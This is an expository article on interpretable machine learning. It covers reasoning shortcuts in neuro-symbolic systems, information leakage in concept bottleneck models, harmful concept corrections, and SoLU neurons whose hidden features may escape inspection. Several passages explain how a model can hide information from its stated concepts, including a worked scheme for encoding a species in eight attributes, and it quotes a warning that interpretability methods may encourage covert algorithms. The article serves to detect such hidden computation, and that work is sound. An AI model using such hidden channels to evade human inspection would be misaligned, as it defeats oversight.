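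Some of MYCIN's labels were also misleading. "Significant" gradually came to cover both evidence of infection and laboratory cultures free of contamination. The certainty numbers combined the likelihood of a diagnosis with the importance of considering it when choosing a treatment, so the 0.3 in Rule 535 isn't simply a 30% chance. Neither problem had to make MYCIN's recommendations worse, so testing the recommendations could have missed both. Clancey and colleagues needed many hours with the people who wrote the rules to untangle them. A trained network's concepts can't be checked this way because nobody chose them.

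### Right answers from wrong concepts

*Neuro-symbolic* systems combine a neural network with written rules. The network scores concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light" in an image, and the rules turn those scores into a decision. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Teso and Passerini, 2023) describes a common belief that the concepts are easier for people to understand because they have to comply with the rules. Designers often train these systems using only the correct decisions as labels, since labelling every concept in every image is expensive.

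The belief is wrong whenever different concepts lead to the same decision. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still makes the car stop at the right times. The paper calls this a *reasoning shortcut*, meaning that the system does as well as possible on its training data while its concepts don't mean what they should. The mistake becomes dangerous if someone reuses the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance may then fail to stop for pedestrians.

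A smaller example shows how completely the concepts can fail. Let the rule be that the answer is *A exclusive-or B*, which is 1 if exactly one of A and B is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network sees a picture of two binary digits and has to report A and B. Two of its possible shortcuts are:

| True A, B | Reported by a network that inverts both | Reported by a network that works out the answer itself | Answer |
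|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The network that inverts both digits gets every concept wrong but still gets every answer right, because the second inversion cancels the effect of the first. More examples can't help, because the table already contains every possible input.

The other network is a clear case of relocation. It always outputs 0 for A and puts the finished answer in the slot for B. The exclusive-or of 0 and the answer is the answer, so the rule returns it unchanged. Someone who read only the rule would think it showed how the system combines A and B, when the network has already combined them.

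*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of this research, counts the shortcuts for this task. The network can report each of the two inputs with answer 0 as either of the two pairs that produce 0, which gives $2 \times 2$ possibilities. The same is true of the inputs with answer 1, so there are $4 \times 4 = 16$ ways to report the digits and always get the right answer, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each digit separately, the only shortcut left is to invert both.

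Training does find such shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic methods on a version with three binary digits, where the answer is their parity. They gave the network the three true digits as input, so it only had to copy them, and the training data covered every combination. They trained each method until they had 30 models with nearly perfect answers, and all 90 models had learned shortcuts. When the researchers made the models treat each digit separately, none learned shortcuts. If the same function reads all three digits, for example, inverting them all changes the parity and gives wrong answers. For adding two handwritten digits, the same restriction reduced the share of models with shortcuts from between 83% and 100% to zero.

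The restriction wasn't enough when the training data left out some combinations. Suppose a system is trained only on the examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would remove the ambiguity. The first forces the system to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. The second then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

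In a larger test of this kind, Marconato and colleagues trained systems on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with only even digits and eight with only odd ones. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is lower when a system misses true cases or raises false alarms. One method scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. That method predicts sums with a separate neural layer, so its sums needn't come from the digits it reports. But a method that uses the rule to produce its predictions had almost the same gap, scoring 98.1 on the sums and 0.3 on the digits.

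They also tested real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. A system that guarantees compliance with its safety rules scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Training it with concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2. Other models trained on concept labels reached only 60 to 62 on concepts, so much of the remaining error probably comes from difficult images and poor labels rather than shortcuts. For some actions, the system trained without concept labels gave every relevant scene the same combination of concepts. Like the network that puts its answer in the slot for B, it seems to have computed the action first and then output concepts that fit it.

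### When training also chooses the rule

In those experiments the researchers wrote the rule that turns concepts into an answer. A concept bottleneck model has to learn this kind of rule as well as the concepts, so it can get both wrong. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods often fail to meet the conditions for recovering the intended concepts and rule, even with several remedies combined.

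Suppose a model has to learn whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data includes every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The model could correctly label each digit 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second label from the first. This fits all the training data (0 − 0, 1 − 1 and 1 − 0), but on the missing combination it gives −1, which isn't a possible answer. So the rule also needs testing on unfamiliar combinations, even if every concept is accurate.

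Language models that write their own rules can have a related problem. The overview by Marconato and colleagues describes work in which Stein and colleagues asked language models to invent concepts and write programs that used them. The programs were highly accurate, but some of the concepts didn't correspond properly to anything in the input.

### How to check a label

Before training, a designer who knows the rule and which combinations of concepts appear in the data can count the possible shortcuts, which are wrong readings of the concepts that would still give every answer correctly. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) introduced software for this. If the count is high, the designer can sometimes change the task. For example, adding a rule that a traffic light is never red and green at once makes it harder to mistake pedestrians for red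 lights, because some pedestrians cross in front of green lights. Training on several tasks at once can also help. In one of Marconato, Vergari and colleagues' experiments, systems that learned only to add scored close to zero on the digits, while those that learned to add and multiply scored over 98. However, the count doesn't predict which shortcut a particular model will learn.

McDermott's test still works after training. A reader gets the model with each node's name replaced by a code number, along with examples of inputs that make the node active and inactive, and has to work out what the node stands for. Someone given the inverted exclusive-or network would soon notice that the node for A is active when A is 0. Renaming that node would fix the label, but renaming can't fix a node that outputs "6" for two different digits, because the information that distinguishes them is gone. The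 reader may also pick a name that fits the examples but fails on other inputs, as researchers may have done with the cat-and-car neuron that Cammarata re-examined.

A more precise check is to score each concept on labelled data not used in training. The tester needs to look at missed cases and false alarms separately, because if pedestrians appear in 3% of the photographs, a node that never detects one is 97% accurate. Correlations are harder to deal with. If nearly every pedestrian in the test photographs is crossing at a red light, a red-light detector will score well as a pedestrian detector. Photographs from other cities would help if people there cross differently. The labels can also be wrong, as some left-turn labels were in the driving data. This check also does not detect leakage.

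Summary statistics can miss large errors. A published metric called *concept collapse* measures how much a network merges different concepts into one. It would detect the network that always reports A as 0, but not the one that inverts both digits, because inversion keeps every combination distinct.

Without concept labels, a tester can train several models to high accuracy and compare the concepts they predict. Disagreement suggests a shortcut, as when one model confuses pedestrians with red lights and another does the reverse. Agreement is weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, since all the models may have learned the same one. A single model's confidence is little help, because these systems tend to be very confident about concepts they have got wrong, according to Marconato and colleagues. Averaging 5 to 10 models trained to find different shortcuts better indicates which concepts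 to doubt.

A tester can separate correlated concepts more easily by changing one thing in the world and checking whether only its node changes. For example, the tester could photograph the same crossing with and without a pedestrian while the light stays green. The pedestrian node should switch on, and the red-light node should stay off. The tester also needs to check the direction of the change. In the inverted exclusive-or network, changing A changes only the node for A, but in the wrong direction, so the network would pass a test that ignored direction. Some things can't be changed alone (rain also wets the road, for example), and an edited photograph may contain traces of the editing that affect the network. The result also applies only to the kinds of scene tested.

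Overwriting a score inside the model, as users of the bird classifier can do, tests how the rest of the model uses the score rather than what the score detects. If someone switches on the red-light node, the car will stop whether that node detects red lights or pedestrians.

The most direct remedy is to give the model correct labels for some concepts during training. The model can still get the unlabelled concepts wrong, as well as unfamiliar combinations of the labelled ones. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2,097,152 combinations. A network that processes each object separately needs far fewer labels, because what it learns about an object in one combination carries over to others.

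Partial supervision can also help very little. In the test with even and odd digits, adding concept labels alone left two of the three methods with digit scores below 1 and raised the third only to 21.5. Combining the labels with a penalty that encouraged using all the digits raised the scores to 88.0, 98.6 and 41.5. The method that scored 41.5 was the one that predicts sums with a separate neural layer, and it scored 99.4 on the sums.

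## Measuring hidden information in concept scores

A concept score can pass all of these checks and still carry information that its label doesn't describe. Checking a label means comparing high scores with low ones, but a later layer can also use differences among the high scores.

Suppose a concept bottleneck model sorts fruit, and its score for "red" is 0.91 for every apple and 0.97 for every cherry. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model correctly labels every fruit red. If the next layer multiplies the score by 100 and subtracts 94, it gets −3 for apples and 3 for cherries, which the logistic function converts to a 5% and a 95% chance of a cherry. The model therefore uses its "red" score to tell the two fruits apart, even though both are red. This is called *leakage*, and a user who looked up the concept would learn only that the fruit is red.

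### Training a concept bottleneck model and correcting it

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two steps. In *independent* training, the image network learns to predict the concept labels, and the final layer separately learns to predict the species from those same labels, which are all 0 or 1. The final layer receives the network's scores only when the model is in use. In *sequential* training, the image network learns first, and the final layer then learns from the scores it produces. *Joint* training adjusts both steps at once to minimise a weighted sum of species error and concept error.

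The choice of training method affects how easily the fruit model can leak. In independent training, the final layer gets a 1 for both apples and cherries, so it can't learn a cutoff at 0.94. In sequential training, it gets the image network's real scores and can learn the cutoff if the network happens to score the two fruits differently. Joint training makes leaking easier still, because errors in naming the fruit also adjust the image network and push the two scores apart.

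The independent model misidentified the species in 24.0% of the bird photographs, the sequential model in 24.3%, the joint model in 19.9% and an ordinary network in 17.5%. Joint training thus closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the other two bottleneck models and the ordinary network, while the error on the attributes barely changed (3.1%, against 3.4% for the other two). Leakage would explain this, but joint training may also have avoided the attribute mistakes that matter most for telling species apart, so the error rates alone don't establish leakage.

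A person corrects a concept at run time by overwriting its score, and the final layer then recomputes the answer. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) distinguishes replacing a score with the true value, which repairs a mistake, from setting it to a chosen constant, which tests how much the concept affects the answer. Both require choosing a number to represent "present". In sequential and joint models, the final layer takes a raw number with no upper limit, and complete certainty would correspond to infinity. Koh and colleagues therefore used the 95th percentile of the concept's raw values for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

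Leakage can make an accurate correction harmful. Suppose the fruit model misses the redness of an apple in shadow, and the user switches "red" on, setting its score to the 95th percentile. If that value is typical of cherries, the model will classify the apple as a cherry. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes a general trade-off in which joint training gives higher accuracy before any corrections but makes corrections less effective.

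### Three measures of leakage

Two of the common measures use *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets them out. Let $C_i$ be the true value of a concept, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score for it, and $Y$ the right answer. *Task leakage* occurs when

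$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y),$$

so that the score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does. If half of the fruits are apples and half are cherries, knowing that a fruit is red gives 0 bits about which it is. The score of 0.91 or 0.97 gives 1 bit, so the task leakage is 1 bit.

*Leakage between concepts* occurs when the score for one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does, that is, when $I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$. If the fruit model also had a concept "small", true only of cherries, its score for "red" would carry 1 bit about size, while the true value of "red" would carry none. When the scores are continuous, researchers have to estimate these quantities, and different estimators can give different results.

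A simpler measure uses only accuracy. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

$$\max(\text{model's accuracy} - \text{best accuracy possible from the true concepts},\ 0).$$

They tested this on small images of clothing, with a deliberately incomplete list of eight concepts. One concept, "tops", covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so a predictor given only the true concepts would have to guess among the three. It could reach at most 60.0% accuracy over all the classes. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, so at least 31 percentage points came from something other than the named concepts.

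The same measure cannot detect leakage on the standard bird data, because the true attributes there are enough to identify every species. The ceiling is therefore 100%, and no model can exceed it. A score of zero does not rule out leakage in other cases either, since a model can leak and still make enough other mistakes to stay below the ceiling.

Leakage can also appear as extra structure in a plot of a concept's scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives an artificial example with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if either is present. Without leakage, the first concept's scores would form one cluster for "absent" and one for "present". With leakage, the "absent" cluster may split in two, because the answer depends on the second concept when the first is absent.

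### The discoveries of 2021

Two papers pointed out the problem within a year of the original models. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found that joint models learn information about the answer before the concept layer, and suggested that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended. This left open whether sequential training, which does not train the image network to predict the answer, would also be safe.

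Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that concept scores can contain hidden information. They had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image and contained no information about the answer, so a model using them should have been right 50% of the time. The sequentially trained model was right 69% of the time.

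The image network had learned only to detect 4s and 5s, but its scores preserved some of the arrangement of the digits, and the next layer used it. A score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and everything else, and a 9 is presumably closer to that boundary than a 0. Even meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries leaked information in this way, and more leaked as the number of concepts grew.

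A second experiment left out a concept that the task needed. Each example came from three independent random numbers, and the answer was yes if at least two were positive. The two concepts were whether the first number was positive and whether the second was, and no concept covered the third. If the first two numbers have the same sign, they determine the answer; otherwise the third does. A predictor given only the true concepts therefore gets an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained bottleneck model got 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75, though both concepts were independent of that number.

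Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model a spare, unlabelled slot for the missing concept. The slot didn't reliably capture the missing information, and it sometimes carried information about the named concepts instead. Forcing the scores to be uncorrelated didn't work either, because one quantity can determine another even when the two are uncorrelated. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with $x^2$ is zero, although $x$ determines $x^2$.

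These experiments are convincing because they are small and artificial. The researchers knew exactly what the concepts contained, so only leaked information could explain the extra accuracy. The experiments don't measure how much a typical model leaks, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that the amount varied with the architecture and training settings.

### Rounding the scores

One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on. The apple and the cherry then both become 1, and the fruit model's accuracy falls to 50%. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect in experiments with deliberately uninformative concepts. Models that passed on unrounded scores were highly accurate, and rounding lowered their accuracy to about 50%, the level such concepts should give.

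Rounding isn't a guarantee, however, because many yes-or-no answers can together carry a great deal. The bird model has 112 of them, so they can carry up to 112 bits. Naming one of 200 species takes only

$$\log_2 200 \approx 7.6 \text{ bits}.$$

The rounded concepts have almost fifteen times the capacity needed to identify the species. Eight concepts would be enough, because eight yes-or-no values can form 256 different codes. An image network could identify the species, encode it in eight of the concepts, and report the other 104 correctly. The final layer could then decode the species, since a linear layer can give each species its highest score when all eight values match that species' code.

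The average attribute error wouldn't expose this scheme. If the eight slots were wrong half the time and the other attributes were never wrong, the average error would be 3.6%, slightly more than the 3.1% to 3.4% in Koh and colleagues' models. Checking each attribute separately would expose it, because eight of them would be no better than chance. Koh and colleagues did this check and found that their models predicted every attribute well, so the models weren't using such a crude code. A code spread thinly over many attributes would be harder to notice.

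The calculation gives only an upper limit on what could leak, and in practice rounding seems to remove most of the surplus information. In the clothing experiment, two designs that pass on only yes-or-no values scored 52% and 58%, below the 60% ceiling. The main evidence against this comes from Mahinpei and colleagues, who found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one would expect. Some models also draw many random yes-or-no samples from each score and average the resulting predictions. This restores some of the information that rounding removed, because out of 100 draws, about 91 would be "red" for an apple and about 97 for a cherry.

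Rounding can't fix a further problem in the bird data. Individual annotators' labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings", including a crow whose wings were out of view. To predict that label, the network has to recognise the crow some other way. Its score would then depend on the species, but would still be correct by all three measures, because they compare the score with the label.

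There is some evidence that this happens. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg, even in an independently trained model. But *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautions against concluding that concept models can't use the right part of an image. Researchers would first have to test them on data with separate labels for each image, where the rest of the bird is less helpful.

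### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. The penalty on attribute errors trains each score to encode its concept, but nothing penalises the score for encoding other information. A score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective.

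Their remedy adds a penalty on the squared distance between each yes-or-no concept's score and a fixed target, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". In the fruit model, this would pull the scores for apples and cherries towards the same value of 3. They also add random noise to the scores, which obscures small differences. A weight, $\gamma$, sets how strongly the penalty counts relative to the accuracy of the final answer.

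Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes off the concept list and tested whether the scores still revealed them. They trained one classifier to guess a hidden attribute from the true concepts, and another to guess it from both the true concepts and the scores. The hidden information in the table is the average share of the uncertainty about these attributes that the scores removed. The first two rows cover simple scenes, and the others cover photographs.

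| Images | Hidden information, ordinary model | Hidden information, strongest penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shapes in a coloured room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
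| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The results on the simple scenes are a clear case of relocation. On MPI3D, the ordinary model named the object's shape almost perfectly, and all its concepts were accurate. When the penalty removed the hidden information, shape accuracy fell by 75 percentage points. Two earlier designs that pass on only yes-or-no values scored 24.2%, so the concepts alone can probably support an accuracy of only about a quarter. A reader who took the original model's concepts as the reasons for its answers would have been wrong about most of those answers.

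The argument about the objective holds for any model trained this way, but the remedy works much less well on photographs. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty left nearly all of the hidden information in place. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for such varied images. The remedy is a training penalty and doesn't guarantee removal, so a designer has to measure how much hidden information remains.

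A small leakage figure can also be misleading, because a little leakage can support most of a model's capability. In the ordinary model on Shapes3D, the scores removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the hidden attributes. The weakest penalty cut this to 2.5%, a reduction of about 86% in measured leakage, yet the model was still right 100% of the time. A stronger penalty cut it to 0.2%, and accuracy fell to 32.2%. A seller who reports "86% of leakage removed" should therefore also report how much accuracy was lost.

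Kalampalikis and colleagues instead tried to prevent leakage by deleting connections between unrelated concepts and classes. In their clothing model, "T-shirt" may depend on "tops" but not on "shoes". Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 57.3%, and the surplus over the ceiling disappeared. They attribute this to a design that allows only the intended flows of information. But a permitted connection can leak too, as the fruit model's single connection from "red" to the fruit does. A score for "tops" could in principle take different values for shirts and pullovers. Deleting a connection guarantees that nothing leaks through it, but the absence of leakage through the remaining connections is an experimental result on one dataset.

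### A benchmark with a known answer

Researchers can rarely tell whether a poor result comes from the model or from bad concept labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing a task in which models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, Glorps and Drents, by features such as head and foot shape. The researchers wrote the sorting rule, so they know which concepts matter.

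The comparison covered four designs. The standard model uses one score per concept. CEM represents each concept with a list of numbers (16 in this test), ProbCBM uses a probability distribution over such lists, and ECBM uses one encoding of the image to predict both the concepts and the robot's type. All four learned from an incomplete concept list, which named six kinds of foot although the test robots had ten.

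The table gives task leakage and leakage between concepts, both of which are zero for a clean model. The last column comes from a different test, in which Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers, rounded to yes or no, and recorded the change in accuracy on the affected robots. This rounding never switches a concept between present and absent, so a model that used only the yes-or-no values would be just as accurate as before.

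| Model | Task leakage | Leakage between concepts | Accuracy change from its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

ECBM shows by far the least leakage on the leakage measures. Its concept scores carry no extra information because, until someone makes a correction, it predicts the robot's type directly from its encoding of the image, without using those scores. After a correction, it predicts from the concepts instead, which is why it lost six points when it received its own answers back.

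The standard model shows the opposite pattern. Its scores contain extra information about the robot's type, but rounding them did not reduce its accuracy. Its final layer was trained on true concept values, as in independent training, so it never learned to use the extra information. The leakage measures detect extra information in the scores, but a second test is needed to show whether the model's answers depend on it. The leakage figures also come from a single training run of each model, so the ranking of CEM and ProbCBM could easily change.

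Feeding a model its own rounded concept scores is a useful test for a buyer because it requires only correct answers to the task, not concept labels. But in some designs, rounding replaces moderate scores with extreme ones, so part of the loss in accuracy may come from combinations of values that didn't occur in training rather than from leakage.

When the concept labels came from software instead of people, replacing the robot models' predicted concepts with the true values usually made the models less accurate. Rounding the predictions lowered accuracy about as much. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that such models rely on leakage. They saw the same pattern on photographs of 25 bird species. Correcting every concept lowered the accuracy of a model with automatically labelled concepts from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised the accuracy of a model with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%. Before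 any corrections, the first model would have looked more than twice as good. The bird figures come from one run, but the gap is large.

### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, as it nearly always is in practice. A model that has to recognise reptiles but has no concept for scales must either get that information another way or make more mistakes. In the main experiment, the models had only 22 of the bird attributes. An independently trained model correctly identified 47.6% of the birds, compared with 73.3% for a leaky model that had 500 additional unlabelled slots as a deliberate side channel.

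The leaky model was no less interpretable than the clean one by the usual standards. Its concept scores were almost exactly as accurate. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five concepts with the largest weights in the clean model and the five inputs, out of 522, with the largest weights in the leaky model. On average, 4.31 of the five matched, about the same as for two clean models trained from different starting weights (4.45). Corrections also still improved the leaky model's answers.

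These results depended on an extra term in the training objective, which penalises the model if its answer is wrong when all the concept scores are replaced with their true values. This teaches the final layer to respond properly to corrected concepts. Without this term, only 2.01 of the five largest weights matched.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the extra part of the representation to hold any information in the image about the answer that the concepts leave out. *Localisation* requires the information about each concept to be in the part that a correction overwrites, so that the correction replaces it and leaves the extra part unchanged.

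The experiment shows that a leaky model can be much more accurate than a clean one and still respond to corrections, but it is less persuasive about interpretability. Comparing only the five largest weights ignores the sum of the small ones. Five weights of 1 add up to 5, while 500 weights of 0.1 add up to 50, so the small weights can together have ten times as much influence. The gap of nearly 26 points between the two models also estimates how much of the leaky model's performance its 22 concepts can't account for. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a clean model would explain no more while making more mistakes. But every answer the clean model gives, right or wrong, follows from 22 scores that a person can look up. The leaky model is probably the better choice for users who mainly want accuracy and the ability to make corrections, but not for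 those who have to justify each decision by its stated reasons.

### Corrections that make things worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions don't make corrections safe. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as anyone likes, and correcting its concepts can still increase its error by any amount.

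The conditions describe what information the representation contains, but not how the final layer's output changes when someone edits one part of it. Suppose a model often misses the redness of cherries in shadow, and its unlabelled slots have learned to compensate by adding evidence for "cherry" whenever the photograph is dark. If a user corrects "red" on a dark photograph of an apple, the score for "red" rises but the extra evidence for "cherry" remains, so the model may call the apple a cherry.

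Verghese and colleagues also measured how often such harm occurs on the bird photographs. They drew 80 different lists of 50 attributes, trained models on each, and corrected the attributes one at a time in 512 random orders. They counted a correction path as harmful if the model's average loss at any point before the end was higher than with no corrections. With Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term, correcting all 50 attributes slightly lowered the average loss, as intended, but 91.2% of the paths were harmful. This matters because hardly anyone will correct 50 attributes for every photograph.

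Their remedy penalises the model during training whenever correcting one more concept increases its loss. Adding this penalty reduced the share of harmful paths to 51.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Models trained with either term had slightly less accurate concept scores than models trained with neither.

A path counts as harmful however small the increase in loss, so the figure of 91.2% makes the harm seem worse than it is. The largest increase on a path averaged 0.0054, about a quarter of the increase that a full set of corrections caused in models without either training term. The new penalty reduced this average to 0.0004. But these are averages over many photographs, and a small average can include a few birds for which a correction turned a right answer into a wrong one. Harm was greater with lists that left out more of the information needed to identify the species, which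 is where the defence of leakage is supposed to apply.

Real users won't correct concepts in a random order either. A radiologist would start with the finding that looks most obviously wrong, and might stop after two or three corrections. A hospital that plans to rely on corrections should test the model with those its own staff would make, and measure both the average improvement and the number of patients for whom the model's answer got worse.

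## Finding work done by unconstrained components

Even if concept scores contain nothing beyond the named concepts, other parts of the model may perform computations that nobody can interpret. A later layer may restore what the constraint suppressed, or a second network may carry information around the constraint. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic tried to make neurons more interpretable and suspected that they had accidentally caused the first problem.

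### Softmax linear units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that a language model's feedforward layers apply to their neurons. The usual function treats each neuron separately. The new one, called SoLU, makes the neurons compete. If $x$ is the list of values going into the function, neuron $i$ gets the activation

$$x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

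The fraction is the *softmax*, which divides a total of 1 among the neurons and gives the largest values by far the largest shares. In the list (4, 1, 4, 1), each 4 gets a share of about 0.476 and each 1 gets about 0.024. Multiplying the values by their shares gives roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the smaller values shrink almost to zero.

A network could represent a feature with one strongly active neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), or spread it over four, as in (2, 2, 2, 2). Both vectors have length 4. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which keeps about 95% of the length, and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps 25%. SoLU therefore favors giving a feature its own neuron during training, which should reduce superposition.

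SoLU by itself seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a *layer normalisation* step after it, which subtracts the list's average from each value and divides by the standard deviation. With this step, models of every size from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters) performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

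Some of the researchers then rated neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 42% and 33%. The researchers rated only 60 neurons from each model, so that last gap is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. The result may also be weaker because neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

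Elhage and colleagues suspected that the normalisation step restored performance partly by undoing the constraint. Normalisation ignores the overall scale of its input, so (4, 0, 4, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.4, 0) both become (1, −1, 1, −1). It can therefore restore a pattern that SoLU has shrunk to a tenth of its size, provided no other neuron is strongly active. If the last value in the weaker list is 8 instead of 0, the difference between the first two values after normalisation is about 0.12 instead of 2. The network could therefore have two tiers of features. Some would have their own strong neurons, while others would be spread over many weak activations and matter mainly when no neuron is strongly active.

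To look for the second tier, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right". Among the weak activations, examples unrelated to those words were much more common after normalisation than before. The sorting was not blind, so the result is informal, though the effect was large.

The ratings would have missed features spread across many neurons, because the raters looked only at strong activations, and at their values before normalisation, while the rest of the model receives the normalised values. Elhage and colleagues warned that these features were probably essential to performance and harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at SoLU's output might not notice them and wrongly conclude that they understood every feature. The researchers also took the recovery in performance with normalisation as moderate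 evidence for superposition. But they had added normalisation because it often makes networks easier to train, which could explain the recovery without superposition.

SoLU is now mainly of historical interest. In notes added to the paper later, Elhage and colleagues were more pessimistic about judging a neuron by its strongest activations, especially in a model trained to make those activations clean. Anthropic's researchers turned to extracting features from ordinary trained networks, and examined each feature at both weak and strong activations. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary models already have one main function, there was also less for SoLU to fix than people believed in 2022.

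### Whether readability has to cost something

*Interpretability isn't Free*, a blog post responding to the SoLU results, argues that designers should expect a penalty like the one SoLU had without normalisation. Training pushes a network to make the most of every neuron. If it packs several concepts into one neuron, that presumably lowers its loss, so a network of the same size with one concept per neuron should do worse. A designer can accept the lower capability or build a larger model. The larger model might have to be enormous, because ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 combinations, and an ordinary network could use each one for a different concept. Adding neurons wouldn't fully solve the problem either, since finer distinctions would always reduce the loss a little further. The post also quotes the writer Gwern's warning that interpretability methods may encourage covert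 algorithms.

One reply was that a model might sometimes be made interpretable without losing performance. Training can get stuck in a *local optimum*, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists elsewhere. Dividing a model into modules with clear interfaces might help training escape a local optimum and make it easier for distant parts of the model to work together.

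The post's argument is strictly correct only for the best possible network of a given size. Training rarely finds that network, and a constraint can sometimes help it find a better one. Schug's linear neurons improved predictions, for example, but some of their computation seems to have moved to the gating network. When a constraint doesn't appear to reduce capability, it may have improved training or shifted computation to another component, and the capability score is the same in both cases.

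### AlphaGo's search and its network

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combines a readable tree search with an unreadable neural network. The search considers a move, the opponent's replies, and the moves that could follow. Anyone who knows the rules can follow a line of play as a series of board positions. But the search can't follow every line to the end of the game, so the network estimates how promising a position is. That estimate reflects a huge number of earlier games, and it is extremely hard to explain how any of them affected it.

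Suppose AlphaGo prefers one move because it leads to a position with an estimated 62% chance of winning, while the best alternative leads to one with 55%. A reader can check that the moves are legal and that the program chose the one with the higher estimate. The reason for the higher estimate lies in the network, which holds much of the program's skill. A programmer could make AlphaGo display a few lines of play that agree with the network's estimate. Those lines might persuade a Go player that the move was good, but the player would still understand only superficially why the network rated the position highly.

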